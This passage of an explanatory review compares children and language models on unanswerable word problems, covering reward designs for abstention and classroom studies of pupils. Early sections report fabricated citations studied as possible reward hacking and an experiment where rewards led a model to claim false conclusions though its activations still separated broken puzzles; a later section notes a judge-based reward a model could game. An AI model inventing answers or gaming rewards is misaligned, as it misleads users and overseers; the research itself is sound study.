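The same objection comes up in research on invented sources. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared versions of open models from different stages of training. Fabricated citations appeared in 4.8% of responses from models that had only learned to predict text and in 56.7% of responses from models with further training. Naboulsi concludes that this doesn't prove the reward caused the increase, since a model that had only learned to follow instructions would also supply citations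 when asked. Proving it would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

### Changing only the reward

Bottman and Oblomkov did this with logic puzzles that resemble missing-premise problems. Each puzzle gives some facts, some rules and a conclusion, and the model must decide whether the conclusion follows. They made half the puzzles by changing one condition in a rule so that the conclusion no longer followed, much as Ouyang cut a link in the TreeCut problems.

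The model was guaranteed a fixed reward for claiming that the conclusion followed, even without a valid proof. On a broken puzzle, where that claim was false, it could get a larger reward by saying that the conclusion didn't follow, but only if it also correctly listed everything that did follow. Before training, it managed this in 77% of its attempts.

Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model correctly rejected 99% of the broken puzzles. After training, it still rejected at least 94% of them when the reward for the true verdict was about 39% higher than for the false one, but at most 3% when the reward was only about 4% higher. The model and the puzzles were the same in both cases, so the rewards must have caused the difference.

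The researchers also trained a linear probe on each model's activations before the final-answer training and applied it afterwards. In the models that now accepted almost every broken puzzle, the probe still separated broken puzzles from sound ones with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, so the activations still contained the difference. This matches the finding that Qwen3-8B could still abstain when the prompt invited it to.

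The experiment shows that a reward can produce the habit, but it did so only by rewarding false claims. Ordinary outcome-rewarded training on solvable problems never rewards a model for answering an unanswerable one, unless the training set contains flawed problems with reference answers. Its effect on unanswerable problems therefore depends entirely on habits carrying over from solvable ones.

### Habits that were already there

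The largest objection to blaming outcome-rewarded training is that models answered unanswerable problems before they received it. In the experiment by Shi, Zhao and Song, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed to refuse 70% of the UMWP problems before this training and 92% after it. Most of the failures after training would therefore have happened without it. GPT-3.5-turbo, which came out before companies sold reasoning models, declined the nonsensical problems used by Strohmaier and colleagues about as rarely as GPT-5 did.

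The habit of answering unanswerable problems may also come from earlier stages of training. The text that models learn from contains many worked exercises and few replies saying that a problem can't be solved. The example responses used in the next stage may have the same bias, as the Tülu results suggest. Training on final answers then strengthens this existing tendency. The effect is clearest in models that have learned to abstain sometimes, because a model that never abstains can't abstain any less.

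The controlled experiments also used small models. None of those trained on mathematics had more than 14 billion parameters, and the runs lasted a few hundred steps. Kirichenko and colleagues found almost no difference in average abstention between Llama models of 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, which makes it less likely that size alone would fix the problem. But the companies that build the largest models can train them on far more varied data, including unanswerable questions.

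### What is known about current frontier models

Outside researchers can't retrain a commercial model with a different reward, but they can change how much it reasons. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on 6,069 instructions for robots, each paired with an image. A robot should decline to carry out some of these instructions. GPT-5.4 abstained less often at higher reasoning levels. The study suggests the extra reasoning led the model to devise workarounds, such as a plausible plan for an impossible task. In *TRIAGE*, by contrast, most models were better at leaving out unanswerable questions when they reasoned longer. Neither result isolates the effect of training, and neither study used word problems.

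*Honesty & Hallucinations* summarizes the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on its tests of the April 2026 model. According to the summary, the model responded honestly to missing context 93.8% of the time, up from 80.8% for the best earlier Claude model. For example, when a request called for a tool the model lacked, it said so and offered an alternative, while earlier models had often made up the tool's output. On questions with false premises, the score rose from 76.0% to 80.0%.

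Anthropic's models improved on both tests while also becoming much better at mathematics. If outcome-rewarded training made them more likely to answer when they should abstain, other parts of their training outweighed that effect on these tests. However, neither test uses school problems with a number deleted, and a developer may choose measures that make its model look good.

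## Changing the reward for models and the lessons for children

Researchers have tried rewarding models for abstaining, which should change their behavior if they answer unanswerable problems because training never rewarded abstention. Researchers have also tried giving pupils problems with missing or irrelevant information, which should help if years of tidy textbook problems taught them to calculate without thinking.

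In one experiment, making a tenth of the training problems unanswerable taught most of the models to refuse. But the models earned points on those problems only by replying "I don't know", which doesn't help a user who forgot to type a number.

### A reward that prefers questions to refusals

Tong and colleagues designed a reward that distinguishes five kinds of reply to a problem with a missing fact. The table shows how it applies to the problem about James's sprints when the length of a sprint is left out.

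| What the model does | Example | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the missing fact | How long is each sprint? | 1.0 |
| Gives a conditional answer | 9x metres, where x is the length of a sprint | 0.6 |
| Abstains | The total can't be determined | 0.3 |
| States an assumption and answers | If each sprint is 100 metres, 900 metres | −0.3 |
| Silently invents the fact | 540 metres | −1.0 |

During training, a language model sorted each reply into one of these categories. About 30% of the training problems lacked a premise, and the rest were sound.

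The team made the flawed problems with a language model, which wrote out each solution as a graph of steps, altered a condition that the answer depended on, and rewrote the text to read naturally. A language-model filter then discarded bad results. Its judgments matched those of human experts on 93% of 556 candidate problems. About 6% of the problems it accepted still had an answer, so the training probably penalized some correct replies.

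For comparison, the team also trained the same models on the same flawed problems with a simpler reward, which gave a point for "I don't know". Each arrow in the table goes from the result with the simpler reward to the result with the graded reward. The first three columns use the team's scale from 0 to 100, on which an abstention scores 50.

| Model | Missing-premise score | UMWP score | SUM score | GSM8K accuracy |
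|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48.7 → 51.7 | 45.7 → 51.5 | 43.0 → 46.9 | 88.0% → 91.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.4 → 57.2 | 52.8 → 56.9 | 42.0 → 46.6 | 89.7% → 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.3 → 53.6 | 55.0 → 55.3 | 45.0 → 51.6 | 83.3% → 81.4% |

The graded reward did slightly better on every set of flawed problems. After training on solvable problems alone, the same models scored only 5 to 9 on problems with missing premises. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving any credit for not answering.

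The comparison also favours the graded reward, because the test uses the same five categories as the training. A model that always replied "I don't know" could not score above 50, however well it recognised flaws. With the usual invitation to say "I don't know", and a test that counted only such replies, Qwen3-8B scored higher with the simpler training, by 95% to 91% on UMWP and by 91% to 85% on SUM. Some of that gap may arise because the test counted helpful questions as failures.

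Still, the larger Qwen3 model could only have scored 57.2 if at least 14% of its replies asked for the missing fact or gave a conditional answer. The "I don't know" training used the same flawed problems, so the difference in scoring probably explains the higher score.

Abstaining became common early in training, while questions and conditional answers spread gradually and later replaced some of the abstentions. One likely reason is that a single stock phrase works for every flawed problem, but a useful question has to name the right fact. The rewards may also have contributed, since moving from silently inventing a fact to abstaining gains 1.3 points, and moving from abstaining to asking a question gains only 0.7.

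### Whether the graded reward makes models doubt sound problems

In theory, this reward should make models question sound problems more often than the simpler one does. Suppose a right answer to a sound problem earns 1 point and any other reply to it earns 0. As before, q is the probability that the problem is unanswerable, and p is the model's chance of solving it if it is sound. Answering now earns (1 − q)p − q on average, because an invented answer costs a point. Asking earns q, so it pays when

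q/(1 − q) > p/2

For an easy kind of problem (p = 0.9), the threshold for q falls from 0.47 to 0.31.

The results don't follow this prediction consistently. Compared with the simpler training, Llama lost some accuracy on GSM8K, but both Qwen3 models gained. All three solved 2 to 4 percentage points fewer GSM8K problems than after training on solvable problems alone. On two broader sets of sound questions, Qwen3-8B matched its score from solvable-only training on one (59.0) and scored slightly lower on the other (53.7 against 56.0). Tong and colleagues don't report how often the models lost points because they asked a question or refused to answer.

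The proportion of flawed problems matters more. In shorter runs, making 10% of the problems unanswerable gave a missing-premise score of 28 and a GSM8K accuracy of 92%. With 50%, the score rose to 53 but accuracy fell to 82%. The team chose 30% as a compromise.

### A reward for stopping at the gap

The reward that Tsvilodub and colleagues designed also penalises reasoning that continues after the model has found the gap. For each response, a judge model looks for the first sentence that mentions missing information. If that is sentence k out of n, the reward is

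r = 0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5(n − k)/n

Here a is 1 if the model correctly answers or abstains, and 0 otherwise. The last term is 0 if the judge finds no mention of missing information.

Suppose a model writes in its 10th sentence that the problem is missing a number. If it stops after 12 sentences and abstains, it earns a reward of about 0.92. Abstaining after 40 sentences earns 0.63, and inventing an answer after 40 sentences earns 0.13.

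One weakness of the design is that a model that invents an answer without mentioning the gap earns 0.5, more than a model that mentions the gap but still answers wrongly. The judge also reads only the first 1,000 tokens, so a model could avoid the penalty by mentioning the gap later. The team checked for this delay and didn't find it. The first mention stayed in about the same place in the three smaller models and moved earlier in the largest. The team doesn't report whether the models became more likely to leave the gap unmentioned.

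The training made the reasoning 44% shorter on average. Responses fell to 591 tokens for unanswerable questions and 689 for answerable ones. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average according to the paper's abstract, or by 17.5 percentage points according to its results section. The prompt already warned that information might be missing, so this gain was in addition to any effect of the warning.

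The penalty for continuing probably didn't cause the gain in abstention, though. The team's credit-only reward, which ignores length, worked at least as well. On GSM8K problems with a missing fact, the four models averaged 69% abstention with the new reward and 71% with credit only. On most other kinds of unanswerable question, the three smaller models' abstention rose from 69% to 77% with the new reward and to 85% with credit only. The new reward did make responses shorter, but it lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about 3 points, a smaller drop than with a plain length penalty.

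Other figures suggest a larger loss of accuracy. Partway through training with the new reward, the three smaller models solved 92% to 95% of the sound GSM8K problems, but by the end they solved only 72% to 76%. Either the later training made the models worse or the two sets of figures aren't comparable, and the paper doesn't discuss the difference. In a separate test, one of these models wrongly abstained on 18% of answerable questions after the training, compared with 33% for a method that uses a probe to interrupt the reasoning. There is no figure for the model without this training.

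### Warnings and pictures for children

The easiest way to change the didactic contract is to tell pupils that some of the problems may be odd. Yoshida, Verschaffel and De Corte (1997), in *Realistic considerations in solving problematic word problems*, tried this with 91 Japanese fifth-graders, using the problems from the 1994 Belgian study. Pupils who got extra hints reacted realistically to 20% of the problematic problems, compared with 15% for those who didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant.

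Other researchers used stronger warnings. They told pupils that some problems might be unsolvable, and asked them to mark these and explain what was wrong. De Corte and colleagues conclude that such measures had weak effects at best.

Drawings did no better. Dewolf and others gave problematic problems to 10- and 11-year-olds in Turkey and Belgium with a drawing of the situation, a warning, both or neither, hoping the drawing would help pupils build a situation model. The rate of realistic reactions was between 9.7% and 13.8% in all four Turkish groups and between 10.5% and 13.6% in the Belgian ones. The team later tracked university students' eye movements and found that many never looked at the drawings. Making students look at a drawing for five seconds before they saw the problem didn't help either.

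The drawings might have been too vague, so Dewolf, Van Dooren and Verschaffel (2016), in *Can visual aids in representational illustrations help pupils*, made them more explicit. They gave seven problems to 288 Belgian pupils aged 9 to 12. One group got plain drawings, another got drawings with an added detail that pointed to the difficulty, and a third got the same detail highlighted in orange. The additions had no positive effect. When the pupils then had to choose the better of a realistic and a routine answer to each problem, the more explicit drawings didn't help either.

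These results could mean that pupils firmly believe real life has no place in mathematics lessons, or that they didn't see the difficulty. A child who hasn't thought of Carl and Georges having friends in common won't think of it just because someone says some problems are tricky. The captain problem would separate these explanations better because its flaw is obvious, but these studies used subtler problems.

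### Lessons built around awkward problems

A more ambitious approach is to change what pupils practise. *Teaching Realistic Mathematics Modeling in the Elementary School* (Verschaffel and De Corte, 1997) reports an experiment with three classes of 10- and 11-year-olds. Kelemen's *Fejlesztő kísérletek a realisztikus matematikai problémák megoldásában*, a Hungarian review of such experiments, gives the details.

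One class of 19 pupils took a special course, while classes of 18 and 17 followed the normal curriculum. The course had five units of two and a half hours each, spread over two to three weeks, and researchers taught it. Each unit dealt with one kind of trap:

- what to do with the remainder of a division, as in the buses problem
- groups that may overlap, as in the party problem
- calculations that can be off by one, such as working out someone's age from their year of birth
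- facts that the text leaves out, such as the rope used up by knots
- quantities that don't grow in proportion, such as the time a girl needs to run a kilometre if her best time for 100 metres is 17 seconds

Pupils worked on the problems in small groups, then discussed them as a class. The researchers also tried to change the class's ideas of what makes a good problem, method or answer, which amounts to renegotiating the didactic contract.

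The special class improved significantly and the other two didn't, although one of those two had received a 15-minute introduction before the final test explaining that routine calculation could give wrong answers to some of the problems. So in a direct comparison between a warning and practice, only practice had a clear effect.

At the end of the course, the pupils had improved more on the kinds of problem they had studied than on related new ones. A month later, they gave realistic answers to about 40% of each. That is well above the 17% in the 1994 study, but most of their answers were still unrealistic after twelve and a half hours of lessons on this weakness.

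Researchers taught the lessons to a single class of 19 pupils, so the novelty of the lessons or the teachers' skill could partly explain the result. Renkl repeated the experiment in Germany, and De Corte and colleagues describe the results as similarly promising.

In a larger experiment, ordinary teachers gave the lessons. *Learning to Solve Mathematical Application Problems* (Verschaffel, De Corte and colleagues, 1999) describes a course for fifth-graders, which according to Kelemen consisted of 20 lessons over about three months. Four classes took it and seven did not. Pupils learned to picture the problem, choose an approach, calculate, interpret the result and check it. They also learned that a problem can have several right answers and that a rough estimate is sometimes better than an exact number.

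The four classes did significantly better on problematic problems, both at the end and three months later, although under half of their answers were realistic. Their beliefs about word problems improved only slightly. They also did better than the other classes on a standard mathematics test.

### Comparing the two kinds of solver

Warnings affect some models much more than they affect children. A prompt to check for missing information more than doubled abstention in the two models that Gu and colleagues tested, with hardly any loss on sound questions. But the wording matters a lot. When Tong and colleagues prompted Qwen3-8B to express its uncertainty in words, it scored only 9.6 on their missing-premise problems, compared with 51.7 after training with the graded reward. With the same prompt, it scored 32 on UMWP.

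The tests also differ. The models mostly had to spot a deleted fact, while the children had to think of something the text had never mentioned, such as the knots in the rope. A fair comparison would give models the planks and rope problems with and without a warning.

New practice changed both children and models, but the models needed far more, about 200,000 attempts over 400 training steps of 512 problems each. For both, the benefit depended on the variety of the problems. The Belgian pupils at first improved most on the traps they had studied. When Tong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on flawed problems in the style of TreeCut, which all have the same structure, it scored only 15 on their more varied test, compared with 47 after training on SUM's five types of flaw.

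The pupils still showed gains after one month in the small experiment and three months in the larger one. The effects of a model's training don't fade between conversations, but further training can undo them, as training on solvable problems did for the Qwen3 models. Nobody checked whether the pupils' gains lasted through another year of ordinary textbooks.

The clearest difference is in the side effects, as several models became worse at sound problems, whereas the pupils in the larger experiment became better at ordinary mathematics. But the pupils' course taught general problem solving, while the models earned extra points specifically for not answering. The small experiment doesn't show whether its pupils became worse at sound problems, because its delayed test consisted of ten problems with a realistic twist, and a pupil who had started to suspect a trap in every problem would have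 done well on it.

### From the remedy to the cause

The training experiments show that models abstain more when abstaining earns points, but they don't show what caused the habit of answering. Rewarding abstention would probably work even if the habit had come from the text the models first learned from.

The evidence about the reward itself is better for models than for children. The comparison of the graded reward with "I don't know" training used the same flawed problems but changed the scoring. The Belgian courses changed the problems, the teaching methods and what counted as a good answer together, so they can't show which mattered.

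There is some evidence that marking could reinforce the children's habit. De Corte and colleagues describe a study in which 332 student teachers marked pupils' answers to seven problematic problems. They marked routine answers, such as 10 planks for Steve, as correct in 56% of cases and realistic ones, such as 8 planks, in only 47%. But these were trainees marking a researcher's test, and the study didn't follow any pupils to see whether such marking changed how they answered. De Corte and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence for the role of schooling is scarce.

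They also describe an experiment that changed children's answers without any new lessons. DeFranco and Curcio asked 20 sixth-graders how many 40-seat buses 328 senior citizens would need, and only 2 gave a sensible answer. The same children then used a practice telephone to order minivans for a class party, and 16 ordered a sensible number. Most of these children already knew that nobody can order a fraction of a vehicle, and used that knowledge once the task no longer looked like a school exercise. The effect may be smaller for other kinds of problematic question, since remainder problems are the easiest of them.

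## Where the comparison with children holds and where it fails

The sixth-graders who ordered minivans by telephone used common sense once the task no longer looked like schoolwork. Similarly, if pupils calculate an age in captain problems because they think a mathematics lesson requires it, they should do so less often in another lesson.

Molina and colleagues gave 48 third- and fourth-graders at a bilingual school in Berlin, nine years old on average, a test in which five ordinary word problems alternated with five that had no answer. One class of 24 took it in a mathematics lesson, with equations on the cover and the title "mathematical test for students". The other took it in a language lesson, with puzzle pieces on the cover and a title that called it a problem-solving test. In one of the unanswerable problems, Marko has 150 friends and Lukas has 23, they decide to give a party, and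 the question is how many songs they would sing. In another, Melissa has 176 cupcakes and gives 28 to her best friend, and pupils had to find the age of the birthday girl.

Pupils in the mathematics lesson calculated answers to an average of 2.87 of the five nonsensical problems, compared with 2.33 in the language lesson. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), but the study was too small to rule out a real one. The published averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 fewer calculated answers in the mathematics lesson to 1.5 more.

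Giving the test in a language lesson also did little to change the setting. Half of the questions were ordinary arithmetic problems, so pupils could easily tell that the test was about mathematics. The researcher told both classes not to leave any question blank, which would encourage a child to write a number in any lesson.

### What children say about their answers

When the researcher discussed the test with each class afterwards, two children gave the kind of reasons you would expect from the didactic contract. A girl in the mathematics lesson said she had written a number because it was a mathematics test and "we have to answer every question". A boy in the language lesson said he understood that a problem made no sense but needed to make up numbers to answer it.

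Other pupils' explanations fit less well with the idea that children set their knowledge aside. The pupil who said "I added the numbers, its math!" also admitted to not really thinking, and saw what was wrong as soon as the researcher read the problem aloud. That child simply hadn't taken in the question. Another defended the answer of 173 songs by saying that each friend could sing one at the party. In the language lesson, one pupil started calculating, reread the problem and crossed out the calculation. Another added the numbers but put a question mark next to the result, knowing it was wrong.

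The analysis used remarks from only 11 pupils, who made them in front of their classmates. In *La construction de réponses à des problèmes impossibles*, Schubauer-Leoni and Ntamakiliro (1994) instead interviewed pupils one at a time. The 22 pupils, aged 10 and 11, came from one class in Geneva. Each solved four problems in writing and then discussed them with the interviewer. Only the first two problems had answers. In the third, pupils had to find the area of a farmer's field with 87 rows of 150 lettuces. In the fourth, they had to find a teacher's age, given 12 boys and 15 girls in the class. Their own teachers had expected them to see through the trick immediately.

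All 22 calculated an answer to the lettuce problem, 16 of them by multiplying. When asked the teacher's age, 16 added the numbers of boys and girls to get 27, three wrote that nobody could know, and three handed in a blank sheet.

In the interviews, the children expressed doubts that didn't show in their written answers. Sam, who had top marks in mathematics, said that 13,050 was right if the question was about lettuces. He thought the problem was impossible if it was about metres, because the text didn't give the shape of the field or the length of a side. He settled on "the area of the lettuces". He rejected the question about the teacher within 30 seconds.

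Elv wrote "27 years" without showing surprise. When the interviewer mentioned that some classmates thought the problem was impossible, he agreed, pointing out that the class could stay the same while the teacher got older, and crossed out his answer. Vap, who had weaker marks, remarked that some old teachers also have 15 boys and 12 girls, but she kept 27 because she saw no other way to find an answer. A fourth pupil, Lam, said at first that nobody could know without more clues. The interviewer then made her choose between writing nothing, writing 27 and writing that it was impossible, and she wrote 27, an answer the researchers admit they extorted.

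They explain such cases with the French researcher Yves Chevallard's distinction between what a pupil thinks privately and what the pupil says publicly. In an ordinary lesson, the pupil's job is to answer the question, not to judge whether it is legitimate. They also cite a 1988 study by Brissiaud, who concluded that all pupils sense something odd about an insoluble problem but some can't bring themselves to reject it.

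Brissiaud's claim may be too strong. Elv objected only after the interviewer suggested that something was wrong with the problem, so he may not have noticed the flaw until then. The same difficulty arises when researchers ask a language model directly whether a problem is flawed and then conclude that it had already detected the flaw when it first answered.

### Whether models have a didactic contract

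A language model has no teacher to please, but training could have taught it the main rule of the school contract, that anything that looks like an exercise has an answer. To test this, researchers would have to keep the flaw in a problem and remove everything that suggests school. They could use the problem about James's sprints and leave out the length of a sprint. In one version, the problem is part of a worksheet. In the other, a runner writes that he does three sprints three times a week and asks how far that is. Neither prompt hints that anything is missing. If models follow something like the school contract, they should ask the runner for the length more often than they object to the worksheet problem, while still answering complete problems in both settings.

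Nobody seems to have published this experiment. Researchers have mostly compared prompts with and without a warning that the problem may be flawed or a statement that the model may abstain. Adding these is more like telling Elv what his classmates thought. The warnings often have large effects, but that doesn't show that school wording causes the models' default behaviour.

Some evidence suggests that school wording isn't the whole cause. Huang and colleagues describe reasoning models as solvers of a "math quiz", but the models they tested rarely asked for a missing premise even when the prompt contained only the problem, with no instruction to solve it. A bare word problem still looks like an exercise, but the car-wash question doesn't, and chatbots still recommended walking there. By contrast, most of the children in the minivan experiment gave sensible answers once the school setting was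 gone.

Models may instead be responding to wording that resembles a familiar problem. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024) took problems in which total output depends on how many people work together, and changed them so that the people walk together instead, which makes their number irrelevant to the distance they cover. The change made the problems easier for humans and much harder for the models. In 52.8% of the wrong answers, the model had used the number of people in the calculation, as the original problems required. A model could make this mistake about one familiar type of problem without having a general rule that problems have answers.

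Adults seem less easily misled by a familiar form. *The Riddle Riddle* also gave its pairs of riddles to 100 adults at Princeton, who each answered six, with no time limit, and explained their reasoning in writing. The study concluded that people reason from what a riddle says and tend to take it literally. But a university laboratory has its own unspoken rules, and nobody was grading the participants as a teacher would.

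### Combining numbers and inventing them

Children's mistakes often look different from the models'. Children typically combine the numbers they have. The lettuce problem is the closest these studies of children come to a missing-premise problem, because the text doesn't say how much ground a lettuce takes up. All 22 pupils answered it with the two numbers in the text. Sam noticed that the length of a lettuce was missing, but he didn't make one up. He explained that he could have found the area if all the lettuces were the same length, but that the text didn't give the length.

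Four of his classmates gave their answers in square metres, which would be right if each lettuce took up exactly one square metre. They probably just added the usual unit for area. Inventing a value was also rare in Grenoble, where only 5 of the 289 pupils in the follow-up estimated an age without using the numbers in the problem.

When information is missing, models are more likely to fill in something plausible. In *Reasoning While Asking* (2026), eight people made about 500 blind choices between small models' responses to GSM8K problems with a missing premise. They marked down an ordinary chat model for frequently making up default values. A reasoning model tended to overthink instead, and people preferred it 20% of the time, compared with 52% for a model trained to ask questions.

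Adults also make assumptions, but of a different kind from those of reasoning models. In a limited review of the mistakes in their study, Tsvilodub and colleagues noticed that people might draw on their own lives, for example by naming their own country's prime minister when a question didn't specify a country. Reasoning models were more likely to estimate a missing number, such as how many students a campus usually has.

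Part of the difference between children and models comes from the problems used to test them. A captain problem supplies numbers that add up to a believable age, and models mostly decline to answer it. The sprint problem omits a length needed for the calculation, and the numbers in the text can't supply it. A pupil given this problem might also invent a length, or might multiply 3 by 3 and answer 9 metres. Researchers could find out by giving children the problems usually given to models.

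Endless reasoning has no good equivalent among children. The Berlin pupils had 20 minutes for ten problems, so they had to move on. The nearest equivalent is perhaps a blank sheet, which 11 of the 289 Grenoble pupils handed in, but it doesn't show whether the child thought for a long time or gave up at once.

### Weak arithmetic as an explanation

o3's perfect score on the PISA problems compares with an average of 41% for 15-year-olds, according to Strohmaier and colleagues. When o3 calculates an answer to a nonsensical problem, the reason is therefore unlikely to be poor arithmetic or trouble following a long text.

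Some children may have answered as they did because they were confused about area. The ten-year-olds in Geneva were only beginning to learn about it, and many children that age still confuse it with perimeter. Vap added 87 and 150 to find the area of the field, and Elv wasn't sure whether to add or multiply. Schubauer-Leoni and Ntamakiliro concede that they can't separate this confusion from the effect of the didactic contract, because they didn't give the pupils an ordinary area problem for comparison.

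The explanation doesn't work for all children, though. The Belgian fifth-graders in the 1994 study, like o3, got nearly all the standard problems right and still ignored the real situation in most of the problematic ones. The PISA figure is also for much older students than those in the captain studies, and Strohmaier and colleagues took it from published results because they had no student data of their own. They think models probably also do better than students on problematic problems, but this is a guess.

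### Which of children's biases models share

Researchers know well which features make some answerable word problems harder for children than others. Opedal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving*, tested whether the same features make problems harder for models. They divided problem solving into understanding the text, planning the calculation and carrying it out, and chose one known difficulty for children at each step.

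The first is consistency bias. Suppose Alice has 5 apples and the question is how many Bob has. Children do better if the text says that Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice than if it says that Alice has 3 more than Bob. Both mean that Bob has 2, but "more" suggests adding when the solver has to subtract.

The second concerns the kind of situation a problem describes. If Alice has 5 apples and gives 3 to Bob, the number she has left is again 5 − 3, but young children find this transfer easier than a comparison between two people. They can often solve a transfer by counting, whereas a comparison requires them to match one quantity against another.

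The third is the carry effect. Children find 22 − 3 harder than 5 − 3 partly because they have to borrow from the tens column, which uses working memory.

For each difficulty, a program generated 500 pairs of new problems that were as alike as possible except for the feature being studied. The team tested 12 models from 2023 and 2024, most of them both with and without a chain of thought. The table shows the accuracy of four models when they used a chain of thought.

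| Model | Keyword fits | Keyword misleads | Transfer | Comparison | No carry | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 70B Chat | 82.8% | 61.4% | 99.0% | 76.2% | 97.0% | 95.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 85.4% | 71.6% | 98.2% | 83.8% | 97.0% | 94.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89.2% | 87.8% | 97.0% | 93.0% | 97.8% | 98.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.4% | 72.4% | 99.2% | 91.4% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

Misleading keywords significantly lowered accuracy in 20 of the 23 tests, and writing a chain of thought usually widened the gap even though it raised the overall score. Nearly all the models did better on transfer problems than on comparison problems. They had no consistent trouble with carrying. Only one of the 23 carrying tests was significant, and in that test the model did better on problems with a carry.

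Opedal and colleagues think the shared biases most likely come from the text the models learned from. In three popular collections of word problems, they counted 15 comparisons with a fitting keyword and 3 with a misleading one, and estimated about 14 transfers for every comparison. People who write word problems may prefer the forms they find easier, since adults also have the consistency bias. When the team used GPT-3.5 Turbo to correct the grammar of the new problems, the model sometimes replaced a misleading keyword with a fitting one.

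If that is right, models and children make the same mistakes without solving the problems in the same way. Opedal and colleagues find it less plausible that both understand texts and plan calculations by similar methods. They couldn't check the first explanation directly because the companies keep their training data secret. They suggest studying biases that children have and adults lack, because adults wrote most of the training text.

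The study compares only whether each effect is present, not its size, because the team did not have the problems from most of the original studies of children. All the models it tested are now obsolete, and nobody seems to have repeated the three tests on newer ones. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) comes closest to repeating the first test. It found that models' comparisons of two quantities shifted towards "more", "less" or "equal" depending on the wording of the question. A chain of thought reduced the effect but did not remove it.

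The carry result needs a qualification because Opedal and colleagues used three-digit numbers, on which the better models rarely made mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. All the models became less accurate as the numbers got longer, and carrying mistakes were one of the two main reasons.

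But these aren't a child's carrying mistakes. They cluster in columns where the digits add up to exactly 9 or 10, so that the model only just does or doesn't need to carry. An example would be answering 39 to 10 + 19, where the last column adds up to 9 and the model carries anyway. A model writes a number from left to right, so it has to commit itself to a carry before it writes the column that the carry comes from. Each of these borderline columns seems to carry its own independent risk p of a slip, so the chance of getting through n of them is

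(1 − p)ⁿ

With a 2% risk of a carrying error per column, a sum with ten such columns would have no carrying errors about 82% of the time. This pattern does not resemble a memory that fills up. The other common mistake was shifting one number sideways before adding. Children misalign columns too, but GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, apparently because it reads long numbers in groups of three digits.

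Studies of other school questions have found both similarities and differences between models and students. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) found that when models, even small ones, get a multiple-choice question wrong, they pick the students' most common wrong answer more than half the time. That would be well above chance if each question had three wrong options. But the probabilities that models gave to wrong answers correlated only moderately with how often students chose them (0.35 for a 72-billion-parameter model). *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models are bad at estimating which questions students find hard. Larger models' estimates were closer to one another but not to the students' results, and the models couldn't convincingly imitate a weak student because they couldn't suppress knowledge the student would lack.

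### Adults on the same kinds of question

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested people and models on questions from the same collections, but the people were adults. They recruited 126 online and analysed the answers of the 83 who passed an attention check. Each participant got six questions, three on mathematics and three on general knowledge, from a pool of 24. Half of the pool was unanswerable, and the mathematics questions in that half were school problems with one fact removed. Participants chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", then typed either the answer or an explanation of what was missing.

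The adults recognised unanswerable questions more often than they would have by chance, but they were better at recognising answerable ones. The difference came from the mathematics questions. So even adults who are looking for gaps miss some in school problems.

People took about as long over answerable and unanswerable questions. The estimated difference was 3%, but the data were compatible with anything from about 13% in one direction to 21% in the other. Harder mathematics problems tended to take longer when they were answerable, but difficulty didn't affect the time spent on unanswerable ones. We would expect this if people stop when they find the gap in a problem.

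All the reasoning models in the study abstained less accurately than these adults. Like the adults, but unlike most of the chat versions of the same models, they did better on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. For three of them, the gap was probably larger than it was for the adults. So reasoning training seems to have made the models more like people in which kind of question they get wrong more often.

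Higher stakes also affected people and models differently. Participants took about 13% longer on questions worth more points than on questions with no mention of points. When a prompt told three small reasoning models that the task was very important and asked for detailed reasoning, they wrote about 290 more tokens on unanswerable questions but only 160 more on answerable ones. The models' extra effort went mainly into questions where more calculation couldn't help. The researchers point out, however, that the participants' bonus of a few pence is a different incentive from an instruction.

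The test was easier for people in some ways. A participant who guessed would be right half the time, and every screen had a reminder that information might be missing. The models also got a warning, but they had to write a free response. Before they started, all participants had read that some tasks have no definitive answer and had seen a worked example of each kind, which removes most of the didactic contract. The pupils in Grenoble and Geneva had no such preparation, so the adults' results show what people can do when they know that abstaining is allowed, but are a poor guide to what a nine-year-old does in a lesson.

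### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have given the same unanswerable problems to both children and current models. Strohmaier and colleagues came closest by taking problems from studies of children, but they compared the models only with results other researchers had published decades earlier.

In Grenoble, 63% of the older pupils wrote that the question had no possible answer, while the five OpenAI models declined only about a third of the nonsensical problems. This gap is weak evidence that ten-year-olds are better at this than GPT-5, because the two groups were tested differently. The pupils saw only problems about somebody's age, which the models also mostly declined, while the models' average includes subtler problems such as Jill's −3 peaches. The pupils also had a line for comments on the problem, whereas the models were told that they were solving a problem.

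Methods for a proper comparison exist. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* analyzes answers from human learners and six chatbots with a technique that test designers use to find questions biased against a particular group. The technique compares test-takers of similar overall ability and looks for questions that one group still finds harder. Researchers could apply it to newly written captain, plank and missing-premise problems to see which flaws are harder for children and which are harder for models. Both groups would need the same instructions, and the researchers would have to decide in advance how to count an answer that also expresses doubt.
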